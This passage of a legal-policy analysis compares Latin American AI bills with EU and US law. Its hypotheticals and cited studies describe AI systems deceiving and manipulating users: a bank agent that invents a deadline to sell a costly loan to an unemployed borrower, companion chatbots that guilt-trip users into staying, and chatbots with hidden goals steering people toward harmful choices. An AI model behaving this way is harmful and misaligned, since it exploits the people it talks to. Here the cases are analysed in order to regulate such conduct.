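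Peru's regulation already prohibits, in substance, using AI to influence people's decisions through deception or coercion, though it sets no fines of its own. Colombia's lapsed Bill 43 would have kept some manipulative systems out of general use. Mexico has no general ban on manipulation by AI, and the proposed constitutional amendments would not create one.

### A debtor and a costly refinancing

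Suppose a borrower has ten monthly payments of US$220 left on a loan, and her bank has told its AI agent to increase refinancing. The agent detects from her account that her salary has stopped. At 11 p.m. it writes to her offering to halve her monthly payments, and falsely says the offer expires that night. The new loan has 36 payments of US$110, so she would pay US$3,960 instead of US$2,200, an increase of 80%.

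An experiment suggests that an agent could learn to manipulate people with little instruction. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional problems with a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden goal of steering them towards harmful options, or one with the same goal and a set of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, 35.8% of people who spoke to the neutral chatbot moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62.3% for the chatbot with the hidden goal alone and 59.6% for the one that also had tactics.

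The supplied tactics made no clear difference, so the goal alone seems to have been enough. The decisions were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money, or less careful when they are frightened of losing their home.

The EU ban fits the borrower's case fairly well. A false deadline is deceptive, and the agent exploited her economic situation, unemployment. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of AI that targets people who live in poor areas and are in serious financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. The bank could still dispute whether US$1,760 is "significant harm", and the answer should depend on how much she has left to live on.

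In Brazil the bank would say that its purpose was to sell refinancing, not to harm anyone. A regulator could infer a different purpose from the agent's design, because the bank rewarded the agent for each sale and gave it access to signs of unemployment. That inference would be much stronger if the bank had ignored complaints for six months. The regulator would also have to show harm to a fundamental right. It could cite consumer protection, a fundamental right under Brazil's Constitution, but the bank would reply that an expensive loan doesn't violate the Constitution.

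Chile's first ban would not help the borrower, because she suffered no harm to her health. The second would fit better, since it covers economic vulnerability and any kind of harm. But the bank would cite the explanatory message from the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, which mentions only "physical or psychological" harm. The article's wording is broader and should prevail.

Since 2021, article 54-C of Brazil's Consumer Code has prohibited lenders from harassing or pressuring consumers into taking credit, particularly those who are elderly, ill or otherwise especially vulnerable. The borrower doesn't need to prove that the lender intended harm or used AI. A court can reduce the interest and give the borrower more time to pay. Article 39 also prohibits businesses from using a consumer's weakness or ignorance to push products on them.

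Colombia's Law 2300 of 2023 limits when and how often lenders may contact consumers to collect debts or send them offers. On weekdays they must stop at 7 p.m., so the 11 p.m. message would be unlawful whatever it said, unless she had agreed to that hour. Argentina's consumer-protection law requires businesses to treat consumers with dignity and prohibits intimidating practices. Chile's consumer agency, SERNAC, issued guidance in 2022 on how existing consumer law applies to AI.

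A limit on contact hours is a blunt rule, but it is easy to enforce because records show when the agent sent a message, and nobody has to work out why.

### A companion that doesn't want the teenager to leave

Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner. Suppose a 15-year-old tells one that it's time for bed, and it replies that it will be lonely and that friends don't leave each other like this. The teenager stays another hour, and this happens most nights for three months.

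For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. On five of the apps, the chatbots answered more than a third of farewells with guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar tactics. The sixth, a wellbeing app, never did, so the product doesn't require such tactics. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity after they had said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment.

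The participants were adults and the chats were short, so the study doesn't measure how much sleep or schoolwork a teenager would lose over three months. That is a problem for applying the bans, which all require some kind of harm.

Under the EU Act, the teenager's age is a listed vulnerability, and the harm from many lost nights can be added together. The case would be strong if the teenager became ill or stopped going to school, and weak after one late evening. In Brazil, the company would say that it aimed to make an engaging product. The words "aim or effect" in paragraph (b) are of limited help against this defence, because the system must first have the purpose of exploiting a vulnerability. Chile's first ban would not apply, because the technique is hardly imperceptible when the teenager can read every word of the guilt-inducing message. The second might apply if the company had trained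 the chatbot to prolong conversations with minors, since changing their behaviour would then be its object.

Both bills would require telling the teenager that the companion is a machine. This would probably change little, because users of these apps generally know that already.

Brazil now has a better law for this case. Senator Alessandro Vieira's Bill 2628/2022 on protecting children online passed the Senate on 27 August 2025 with the support of hundreds of civil-society organisations, according to Itabira Online. It became Law 15.211 in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It covers digital products and services aimed at children and teenagers or likely to attract them, so a companion app can't avoid it just by stating in its terms that users must be adults.

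The law requires companies to design their products and default settings to avoid compulsive use by minors. They must also review their AI tools regularly with experts and let users switch off nonessential functions. They may not use profiling or emotional analysis to target advertising at minors. A chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for saying goodbye seems to breach the duty on compulsive use, even if no one intended harm. ANPD enforces the law, and fines can reach R$50 million per violation.

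Brazilian authorities had already acted against chatbots without an AI law. In August 2025 the federal attorney general's office, relying on existing protections for children, told Meta to remove chatbots that presented themselves as children and held sexual conversations.

The new statute protects lonely adults much less than it protects minors. For adults, Brazil would have to rely on the Consumer Code's rule against exploiting weakness, which is easier to apply to a purchase than to hours of free conversation with an AI.

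Coalizão Direitos na Rede also wants the AI bill to treat large-scale recommendation systems as high risk when they aim to maximise the time people spend on a service. This would cover a video feed, but probably not an AI companion that keeps a user talking one to one, because the proposal refers to curating and distributing content.

### A chatbot that recommends a candidate

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about health policy, and after ten minutes the chatbot recommends a presidential candidate. If its facts are right and it gives its reasons openly, this is ordinary persuasion. None of the bans would apply, because voting for a different candidate doesn't in itself harm the voter. A chatbot that lied about where to vote would be different, because the lie could keep people from voting.

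Several large experiments have measured this kind of persuasion.

| Experiment | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | 900 people in the US debated a human or GPT-4, which in some debates had personal data about them | With personal data, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of increasing agreement; without it, no clear difference |
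| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* | 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models | Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27% |
| Lin and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | Voters in the US, Canada and Poland talked to a model that favoured one candidate | About 4 points on a 100-point scale among likely Trump voters in the US; about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland |

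The first two experiments seem to conflict on whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. It made a large difference in Salvi and colleagues' experiment but little in the much larger British study. Salvi and colleagues' estimate of 81% is imprecise, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%. The British result is more reliable, and it suggests that a law aimed only at personalised messages would miss most of the persuasive effect.

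Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by supplying many factual claims, and as they supplied more claims, more of them were wrong. A voter can't easily check 25 claims during a short chat. This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from deception, because the chatbot may mislead people without deliberately lying.

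In the election experiments, a shift of 4 points on a preference scale does not mean that 4% of voters change sides. The participants also agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, which many voters would never do. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well persuade better.

Labels are unlikely to protect people from manipulation by AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy messages. The messages moved their opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the label saying whether an AI or a human wrote the message, but the label did not significantly affect how much their opinions changed.

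For the October 2026 election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) required campaigns to disclose AI-generated content and banned deepfakes of candidates. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody could publish new AI-made or AI-altered content showing candidates or other public figures. The court also prohibited AI providers from letting their systems recommend candidates, even when a user asked.

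That last rule applies to the voter's case without proof of intent, deception or harm. It is also quite restrictive, since a voter may want help in choosing, and a newspaper columnist is free to give it. The better argument for the rule is that a chatbot can give millions of people slightly different advice in private, while a columnist's readers can all see the same column and criticise it.

The rule can be hard to apply. If a user asks which candidate would cut taxes and the chatbot names one, it has answered a factual question, but the user may take the answer as a recommendation. A chatbot could also change someone's view of a policy without naming any candidate, the effect the British experiment measured.

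Enforcement is harder too, because only the user sees a private chat, while anyone can report a fake video on social media. The court could have testers put the same 500 questions to each major chatbot every week and look for systematic favouritism. This would find consistent bias, but not advice that appears only in long personal conversations.

Chilean senators have proposed penalising coordinated networks that simulate public participation, such as "bot farms", according to Senado de Chile's *Buscan sancionar manipulación digital de la opinión pública* (2026). Their motion would also make companies criminally liable, bring such networks under campaign spending controls, and protect legitimate digital campaigning. It was before the Senate's constitution committee in September 2026. The motion could cover an AI agent that runs 1,000 fake accounts, but not a chatbot that openly tries to persuade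 one voter, because the chatbot does not simulate public participation.

### Why deepfake laws don't fill the gap

Legislators have found it easier to agree on deepfakes. In July 2026, Chile's Chamber of Deputies gave general approval to a bill on "digital integrity", with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The bill covers AI-generated or altered content that simulates a person's image, body or voice, and sets penalties for offenders and duties for platforms, according to Zecchetto's *Proyecto de ley para proteger la identidad digital de las personas* (2026). People would have to consent before anyone made or shared a realistic imitation of them. Heirs could act against unauthorised imitations of the dead, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026), which reported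 the Chamber's approval in August.

Mexico's Chamber of Deputies unanimously approved changes to the federal criminal code that would make it a crime to share intimate images, videos or recordings without consent, whether they are real, simulated or edited, El Cronista reported. If the law covered only real images, a person who published a fake nude could argue that it didn't show the victim's real body.

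These measures protect the person whose face, body or voice someone has copied, and they depend on whether that person consented. The bank's agent, the companion and the political chatbot don't have to imitate anyone. They harm the person reading their messages, who agreed to the conversation and may have started it.

Deepfake laws also deal with a finished item, such as a video, that a court can examine and a platform can remove. In a manipulative conversation, each message may look harmless, and the pressure may come from timing, repetition and what the system knows about the user, so removing one message would achieve little. A regulator would need whole conversations from many users and the goals the company gave the system, but the deepfake measures don't require companies to keep or hand over either.

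## How far do the texts follow European and US law?

Brazil's and Chile's bans on manipulation are adapted from the EU AI Act, as is much of the rest of both bills. Brazil's Senate kept the act's basic structure but added individual rights and rules on copyright and work. Chile's 2024 bill follows the European text more closely, though partly from a draft that never became law. US law has had little visible influence on any of the region's bills, although Chile's present government wants to look to it for ideas.

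### What Brazil and Chile borrowed

The European column is based on *Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial* (Parlamento Europeo, 2024), the Spanish version of the text the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. Chile's government filed its bill two months later.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil, Senate text | Chile, 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
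| Tiers | Banned, high risk, transparency duties, everything else | Banned and high risk, with general duties for the rest | Four, as in Europe |
| Bans added | – | Autonomous weapons; systems for producing child sexual abuse material | Emotion inference at borders and in criminal justice; systems that harm people's honour or sexual development |
| Bans dropped | – | Indiscriminate collection of faces; emotion inference at work and school; sorting people by sensitive biometric data; social scoring by companies | Predicting crimes from profiling alone |
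| High-risk uses | Listed in the act, with credit scoring | Listed in the bill, without credit scoring | Left to a ministry |
| Roles | Provider, deployer, importer, distributor, representative | Developer, distributor, deployer | As in Europe |
| General-purpose AI | Separate duties, heavier for the largest models | Separate duties, with no numerical threshold | No separate chapter |
| Rights of affected people | Complaint; explanation of some high-risk decisions | Explanation, contestation and human review of high-risk decisions | Complaint |
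| Copyright | Summary of training content; respect for owners' objections | Summary of protected works; payment to owners | Exception for mining text and data |
| Work | Employers must tell workers about high-risk systems | Public guidelines on job losses and training | No separate rules |

The shared definition of AI is weak evidence of European influence, because Chile's bill took its definition from the OECD and the EU also aligned its own with the OECD's. The risk tiers are better evidence, since Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024) describes its risk-based approach as similar to the European act's. The deputies' bill of April 2023 was also based on the European act, which was still a proposal at the time.

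Parts of the Chilean bill match the negotiating position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Both texts ban emotion inference in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, exempt approved therapeutic uses from the ban on subliminal techniques, and set out general principles such as human oversight and technical robustness. EU negotiators later narrowed the emotion ban to workplaces and schools and moved the principles to the preamble of the AI Act. European guidance interprets the final act, so a Chilean court could use it for some articles of the bill but not for others.

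Brazil's additions have more to do with domestic politics. The EU act did not need to cover human review of automated decisions because article 22 of the GDPR already did, but Brazil's data-protection law no longer guaranteed a human reviewer. The 2023 draft of the AI bill, reproduced by Senado Federal, therefore created its own individual rights. Even after senators narrowed them, the bill gives individuals more rights than the EU act does on its own.

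Brazil's Senate text would require commercial developers to pay copyright owners for using protected works in training, which the EU act does not require. The copyright rules came after a campaign by musicians and other artists. Congresso em Foco reported that a group led by the businesswoman Paula Lavigne met Senator Pacheco, who had introduced the bill, and the government's leader in Congress. Chile's 2024 bill would instead have let developers mine published works without payment, within limits.

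The rules on work are milder and mostly require public authorities to write guidelines on reducing job losses and training workers. Chile's government is also relying mainly on training to help workers adapt, though Science Minister Ximena Lincolao acknowledged that AI will increase unemployment, according to Gómez (2026) in *Ximena Lincolao*.

For a refused borrower, the most important difference is that Brazil's senators deleted creditworthiness assessment from their bill's list of high-risk uses. The EU act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. A European applicant would therefore not need to argue about whether a loan is an "essential service", as a Brazilian applicant might.

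Neither country copied the EU's fines. A company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with revenue of R$50 billion, 3% is R$1.5 billion, or 30 times the Brazilian bill's maximum. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but a bank would still consider the difference when deciding whether to comply.

### Europe postpones its own rules

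The EU has since amended the AI law that Brazil and Chile used as a model. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to start in August 2026. Listed uses such as lending must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

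The amendment also added bans on "nudification" apps and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Brazil's Senate had put a ban on systems for producing such material in its bill two years earlier, though this doesn't mean that the EU copied Brazil. A country that simply reproduced the 2024 act would have had neither ban.

Amunátegui and colleagues argued in December 2025 that a long delay to the European act was practically useless and exposed weaknesses in its design. They are right about one weakness, since the European Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. A Chilean ministry with far fewer specialists would struggle even more to write such standards.

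The amendment postponed the duties but kept the tiers. Because of the delay, no company has yet had to run a loan agent under Europe's main high-risk rules. Neither side in Chile's debate about whether the tiers work can therefore cite borrowers those rules have protected or products they have stopped, and both sides rely mostly on predictions.

The EU's AI Act never mentions AI agents, and European institutions have said fairly little about how it applies to them. Under Commission guidelines from February 2025, a system must be able to act with some independence from human involvement to count as an AI system, which an agent plainly can. When deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Commission must consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, under an annex to the act. Developers of the most capable models who follow a voluntary code of practice from July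 2025 also assess the risk of losing control over them.

These rules are more specific about autonomy than anything in the Brazilian or Chilean bill. However, they mainly concern large models, and most of a bank's problems come from how it connects a model to customers' records and its payment system. They leave unclear whether a chat and the loan decision that follows it count as one use or two. A legislator who copied the EU act's risk tiers would also copy this uncertainty.

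### What "the US model" can mean

The United States has no general federal AI statute to copy. Chile's 2024 bill describes the US approach as self-regulation, citing voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in July 2023. In a July 2024 presentation, Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, listed President Biden's executive order on AI alongside the EU act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms (Etcheverry, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

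US federal policy has since moved closer to controlling the most advanced models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

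This fits poorly with the Chilean government's promise that AI will not need prior authorisation. The government could reply that Chile develops no frontier models and that an ordinary US bank needs no AI licence. Both points are true, but they show that "following the US" leaves much undecided.

Older US law is more useful to someone refused a loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, lenders must generally notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and refused applicants are entitled to the specific reasons. Both rules apply whether software or a person made the decision. Chilean consumer law already contains a similar right to written reasons, so Chile would have little to adopt from US law on this point.

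State laws are closer to the Latin American bills, but they differ from one another and have also been changing.

| State rule | Stage | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI law | Passed in 2024; legislators replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 | Notice of automated decision technology; after a refusal, reasons, correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
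| California's rules on automated decision technology | In force since January 2026; companies already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 | Notice, information about the logic and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bans certain uses if the company *intends* harm or unlawful discrimination |

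Colorado's original law was the nearest US equivalent to the European model. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and deployers to assess the systems' impact. Legislators postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. The new version drops most of the preventive duties and focuses on people who receive an unfavorable decision, which makes it look more like data-protection law.

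California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The bank's clerk would fail the second condition. Many loan applicants would not benefit from the rules, because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial-privacy law covers. Brazil's data-protection authority could still use the three conditions to explain what "solely" automated means.

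The Texas act has a weakness that critics also see in Brazil's manipulation ban, which is that it depends on a company's intention, and intention is hard to prove. Under the Texas act, unequal results alone are not enough to show intent to discriminate. If a lender's agent refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another, the gap should prompt an investigation, but the state would need further evidence, such as an email ordering the difference. Texas and Brazil both limit their bans on social scoring to government bodies. Brazil's senators approved their text before Texas passed its act, so they can't have copied it.

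State rules may also change again. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A Latin American legislator who copied Colorado's or California's laws would be following a policy that the US federal government opposes.

Neither Chile's 2024 bill nor Etcheverry's presentation includes any of these state laws among its foreign models. Amunátegui and colleagues mention California's separate 2025 law on large AI developers, which they say covers more than half of the world's most important AI companies. Chile's present government has named the United States as a model but has not said which US law it has in mind. Corvalán (2026) reports in *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* that a government delegation visited NASA and the White House in September 2026 to learn about standards and governance.

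Singapore's approach, the Chilean government's other model, would be easier to adapt. Amunátegui and colleagues report that Singapore has no general AI law and that its regulators rely on guidance and industry-specific rules. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to decide when a human must approve an action. A Chilean bank that followed this advice would probably make fewer wrong payments than one that only met the 2024 bill's design rules. But guidance gives a borrower who is refused a loan no legal claim, so Chile's financial regulator would have to make parts of it binding.

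### Do European rules spread through market power?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. Companies want access to the European market, and making one compliant product may be cheaper than making several versions. Other governments may then adopt similar laws, partly because their own exporters already comply. In *La ley de inteligencia artificial de la UE*, Campusano and Giesen (2024) expect the EU to benefit from this effect and think its AI Act could become a global standard.

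The EU AI Act has a wide reach. A credit bureau in Santiago that scored applicants for a bank in Madrid would have duties under the act because the bank used the scores in the EU, but it would have none if it did the same work for a bank in Valparaíso.

Companies are more likely to extend European protection to Valparaíso voluntarily if separating the two markets is expensive. A developer that builds logging and a stop button into its loan agent for European customers has little reason to remove them for Chilean ones. Spain's two largest banks, Santander and BBVA, have major Latin American subsidiaries and might prefer one system for the whole group. But explaining refusals, training reviewers and answering complaints cost money for each customer, and a bank can easily limit these services to Spain.

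AI companies can also treat Europe separately. In 2024 Apple delayed some AI features there and Meta withheld a model, both citing regulatory uncertainty. So although Europe's market power explains some features of imported products, it is unlikely to ensure that a person reviews the decision when a borrower in Chile is refused a loan.

It also doesn't explain the bills well. Chilean deputies copied the European proposal before the EU had passed it, when no company had to comply. A simpler explanation is that Europe offered a complete text. The EU publishes its laws in Spanish and Portuguese, and Latin American lawyers share much of Europe's civil-law vocabulary. The region's data-protection laws already followed European ones. Argentina's, for example, adapted a French provision from 1978. A drafter in Santiago could start from a European article that colleagues would recognise, but would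 have to translate a Colorado statute into Spanish and adapt it to civil law.

### Data transfers and trade pressure

The EU influences data protection more directly. If the Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, European companies can send data there without special contracts. Argentina has had such a decision since 2003 and Uruguay since 2012, and the Commission confirmed both in January 2024. It adopted one for Brazil in January 2026.

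These decisions give the three countries a reason to keep their rights against automated decisions. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that adequate protection includes safeguards on such decisions, among them a right to know the reasons. They don't require countries to copy the AI Act. Brazil obtained its adequacy decision while Bill 2338 was still in the Chamber, even though its data law doesn't guarantee a human reviewer. The decision would probably survive if deputies weakened the bill, but it might not if they repealed article 20 of the data law.

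Chile has a stronger reason to care about adequacy, because it has no EU adequacy decision and its new data law doesn't take effect until October 2027. That delay probably affects its chances of getting a decision more than what happens to the AI bill.

The US applies pressure through trade. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Bolsonaro and Brazil's treatment of US technology companies. The US trade representative then opened an investigation that covered, among other subjects, digital trade, limits on data transfers and Brazil's payment system, Pix. An AI law that made American developers pay for training data would give the US government another reason to complain.

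There is little sign that US trade pressure has decided the AI bill's fate. The Senate had already weakened the bill by December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Brasil de Fato attributed an earlier failed committee vote to lobbying by technology companies and Brazil's industry confederation, and to resistance from right-wing parties. The 2026 delays also had ordinary causes, including an unfinished report and an election. In early December the Chamber passed a competition bill aimed at large platforms, which was a more obvious target for US retaliation than the AI bill. Trade pressure may still influence individual articles, especially those on copyright, but domestic lobbying explains more of the bill's course so far.

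Argentina has aligned itself more closely with the United States. In a joint statement on trade in November 2025, it committed to recognising the US as an adequate destination for personal data. European data can already flow to Argentina under the European Commission's 2003 adequacy decision, so the Commission may ask what happens when Argentine companies send that data on to the US. Companies that serve European customers could lose more from a problem with that decision than they would gain from a promise to leave AI unregulated.

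Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada already limits what a new Mexican AI law could require. The agreement generally prevents governments from demanding source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for selling software. Regulators and courts may still demand them for a specific investigation. Mexico could examine a US developer's loan agent after complaints of discrimination, but it could not require every such developer to hand over its code before launch.

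### Copy Europe, or write something else?

The case for copying is mainly practical. Drafting a new law takes years and expertise that a small ministry may not have. Courts and companies can use European guidance to interpret a copied text, and a local firm that wants to sell in Europe can prepare one set of documents. Even Amunátegui and colleagues, who oppose the Chilean bill, count its alignment with international rules among its strengths.

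Their main objection is that Chile has a smaller industry, fewer resources, and newer data-protection and cybersecurity rules than Europe. They cite a Senate committee that concluded in 2023 that Chile was not ready for a framework law, and other experts who would put data protection and cybersecurity first. Putting the data law first would make sense if Congress had not just postponed it, but now a borrower could be left waiting for both the data law and the AI law.

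They also argue that general-purpose models have made it impossible to classify risk by function. This seems too strong, because a regulator may not be able to classify the model inside the bank's agent but can still see that the bank is using the agent to lend money. The objection applies better to laws that put a whole product in one tier than to laws that classify its uses.

In the opinion article *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) argues that Chile should debate which form of governance would both protect people and help the country develop its own AI capacity, rather than whether to speed the technology up or slow it down. This question allows for a third position, in which rules designed for Latin America would start from the fact that the region's banks, hospitals and ministries import most of the advanced models they use.

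The Chilean data-protection agency has little power over how a laboratory in California trains a model, but much more over a bank in Santiago, which chooses the agent's goal, gives it access to accounts and employs the clerk. A law suited to a country that imports AI could therefore place most duties on deployers and require them to buy only from developers who agree to supply logs, test results and notice of changes. Large public buyers could put the same conditions in their contracts without waiting for a statute.

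Limited budgets are another reason for Chile or Brazil to accept a developer's European documents as evidence of how it built an agent, and to use their own inspectors to test what happens locally. Ten inspectors working in pairs, with a month for each system, could examine at most 60 systems a year. They would waste much of that time if they repeated checks that European authorities had already made. The European documents would be unlikely to show that the agent misreads Chilean payslips or treats irregular income from street trading as a sign of fraud.
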